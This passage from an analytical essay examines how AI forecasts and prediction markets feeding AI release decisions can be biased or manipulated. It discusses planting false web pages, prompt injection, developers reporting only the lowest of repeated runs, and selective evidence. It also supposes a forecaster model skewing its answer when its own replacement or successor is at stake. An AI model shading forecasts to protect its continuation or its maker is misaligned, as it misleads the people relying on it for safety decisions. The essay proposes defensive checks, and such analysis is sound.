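Nobody earns money by correcting a biased AI forecast, so Hanson's defence does not apply. But the developer can run the forecaster in private, so an outsider trying to influence the answer cannot see whether they have succeeded.

The most obvious way to manipulate an AI forecaster is to plant false web pages for it to find. Security researchers have shown that instructions hidden in a web page can redirect a language model that reads it, an attack called prompt injection. There is also good evidence that search results change forecasts. The leaked pages that Alur and colleagues found made one model look better than the market. Those pages were genuine, and nobody was trying to mislead the model. Somebody could perhaps lower a forecast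 from 1% to 0.1% with false pages that look like ordinary news, but this is an inference and not a finding of that study.

Wording also affects forecasts. In Kim and colleagues' test, better instructions made GPT-5.1's forecasts about earnings calls more accurate, but that does not show that a developer could get whatever answer it likes by rephrasing the question. A developer could more simply ask repeatedly and report only the lowest estimate. If the forecaster's answers centre on 1% and their log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 from run to run, the lowest of ten answers would typically be about 0.2%. At $8 a run, the developer could turn "delay" into "release" for $80 without writing anything false.

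A developer can also manipulate the forecast through its choice of evidence. The developer writes much of the public record about its own model and decides which unpublished tests to give the forecaster. Even an honest forecaster will underestimate the risk if it isn't given the results of a test the model failed.

The forecaster may also come from the company whose product it is judging. It might favour its maker, but this is a conjecture. The developer could easily investigate it by asking models from companies A and B about comparable releases by both. If A's model gives A's release a 0.2% risk and B's release a 0.6% risk, while B's model gives the reverse, each probably favours its own maker. If both models rate A's release as safer, A may have better safeguards.

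A model could have a more direct stake, for instance if the decision is whether to replace it or to release its successor. The accuracy results from ForecastBench and FutureEval do not test for this, because the questions in those benchmarks do not decide the model's future. Whether a stake would change the forecast, and in which direction, is conjecture. The developer can reduce this risk by using another company's model and describing the release without saying what depends on the answer.

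### When every source makes the same mistake

Forecasts can all be wrong together even if nobody manipulates them. Li and colleagues compared the squared errors, question by question, of the six models they had tested without web search, four from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.42 for events before 2025, most of which the Claude models could have read about in training, and 0.62 for events from mid-2025 onwards, which mostly came after the models' training. For these later events, the correlation was 0.75 within the Claude family and 0.53 between the two families. Li and colleagues attribute this to shared hedging.

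Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome gives every forecaster a large error, so the figure can't go straight into the formula for combining forecasts. But if the errors themselves had equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, averaging *n* models would leave 0.6 + 0.4/*n* of a single model's error variance. Four models would leave 70%, and a thousand would still leave about 60%.

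Choosing models for their different mistakes can improve a combined forecast. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models on Manifold questions and trained a formula to combine them. The formula tended to give the most weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and hardly favoured the accurate ones. On 94 questions from after all the models were trained, it had a Brier score of 0.241, against 0.313 for a plain average. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the models' forecasts, which were also made without search, contained little useful information to combine. A simpler formula, based on the difference between two models' forecasts, scored 0.243. It can only produce answers between 27% and 73%, so it would be useless for forecasting a rare disaster.

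*TimeSeek* found that the models' errors are still only modestly correlated with the market's. That correlation could rise if most traders consult the same few models before they bet. A price that repeats a model's forecast is not an independent check on it, however many people have traded.

If traders only copy the AI forecast, a developer that treats the market price as independent evidence counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the developer starts with a risk estimate of 3%, and a reassuring AI forecast justifies dividing the odds by four. The risk is then about 0.8%, and the developer should delay release. If it treats a low market price as equally strong, independent evidence, it divides the odds by four again, gets about 0.2% and releases the model, although the correct estimate is still 0.8%.

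If AI forecasters copy the market and traders copy the forecasters, that would also protect a manipulator. Suppose somebody pushes a price from 1 cent to 0.2 cents, and traders ask an AI forecaster whether that is too low. A forecaster that starts from the price might answer 0.25%, and few traders would then bother to trade. This loop is a conjecture, but there is evidence for its parts. Models that see a price tend to move their forecasts towards it. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders undid less of a manipulation the more they based their beliefs on the price, and none of it when they relied on the price completely.

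### Checks before using either number

The simplest check is to get an AI forecast made without access to the market price, and to record it before looking at the market. Blocking the exchanges' websites is not enough, because news articles quote their odds. The developer can then rerun the forecaster with the price. If the blind forecast is 1%, the price is 0.15 cents and the second forecast is 0.2%, the second forecast mostly reflects the price.

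A sponsor might save money by opening the market at an average of AI forecasts. If the developer did this, an unchanged price doesn't confirm the average, because every trader may have agreed with it or nobody may have looked. The developer should count as confirmation only trades by people who had some other source of information, but these people are hard to identify on a pseudonymous exchange.

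To guard against its own wishful thinking, the developer can fix the question's wording, the evidence and the number of runs in advance, and have somebody outside the release team keep every answer. It can also ask the forecaster for the chance that no disaster happens. If the forecaster gives 0.1% for the disaster and 99% for its absence, the second answer implies a 1% chance of disaster. The two answers then fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and neither is precise enough to use. The developer can also remove one web source at a time to see whether a single page is responsible for a low forecast.

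A market's average price over several weeks is harder to manipulate than its price on one announced day. Deck and colleagues also found signs of manipulation that an observer could use. Rounds with a manipulator had about 26 trades on average, compared with 16 in rounds without one. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the bids and offers, so the balance of unfilled bids and offers still contained information when the price did not. The forecasters who earned most had followed that balance. Deck and colleagues leave open whether a manipulator who knew this could fake the offers too.
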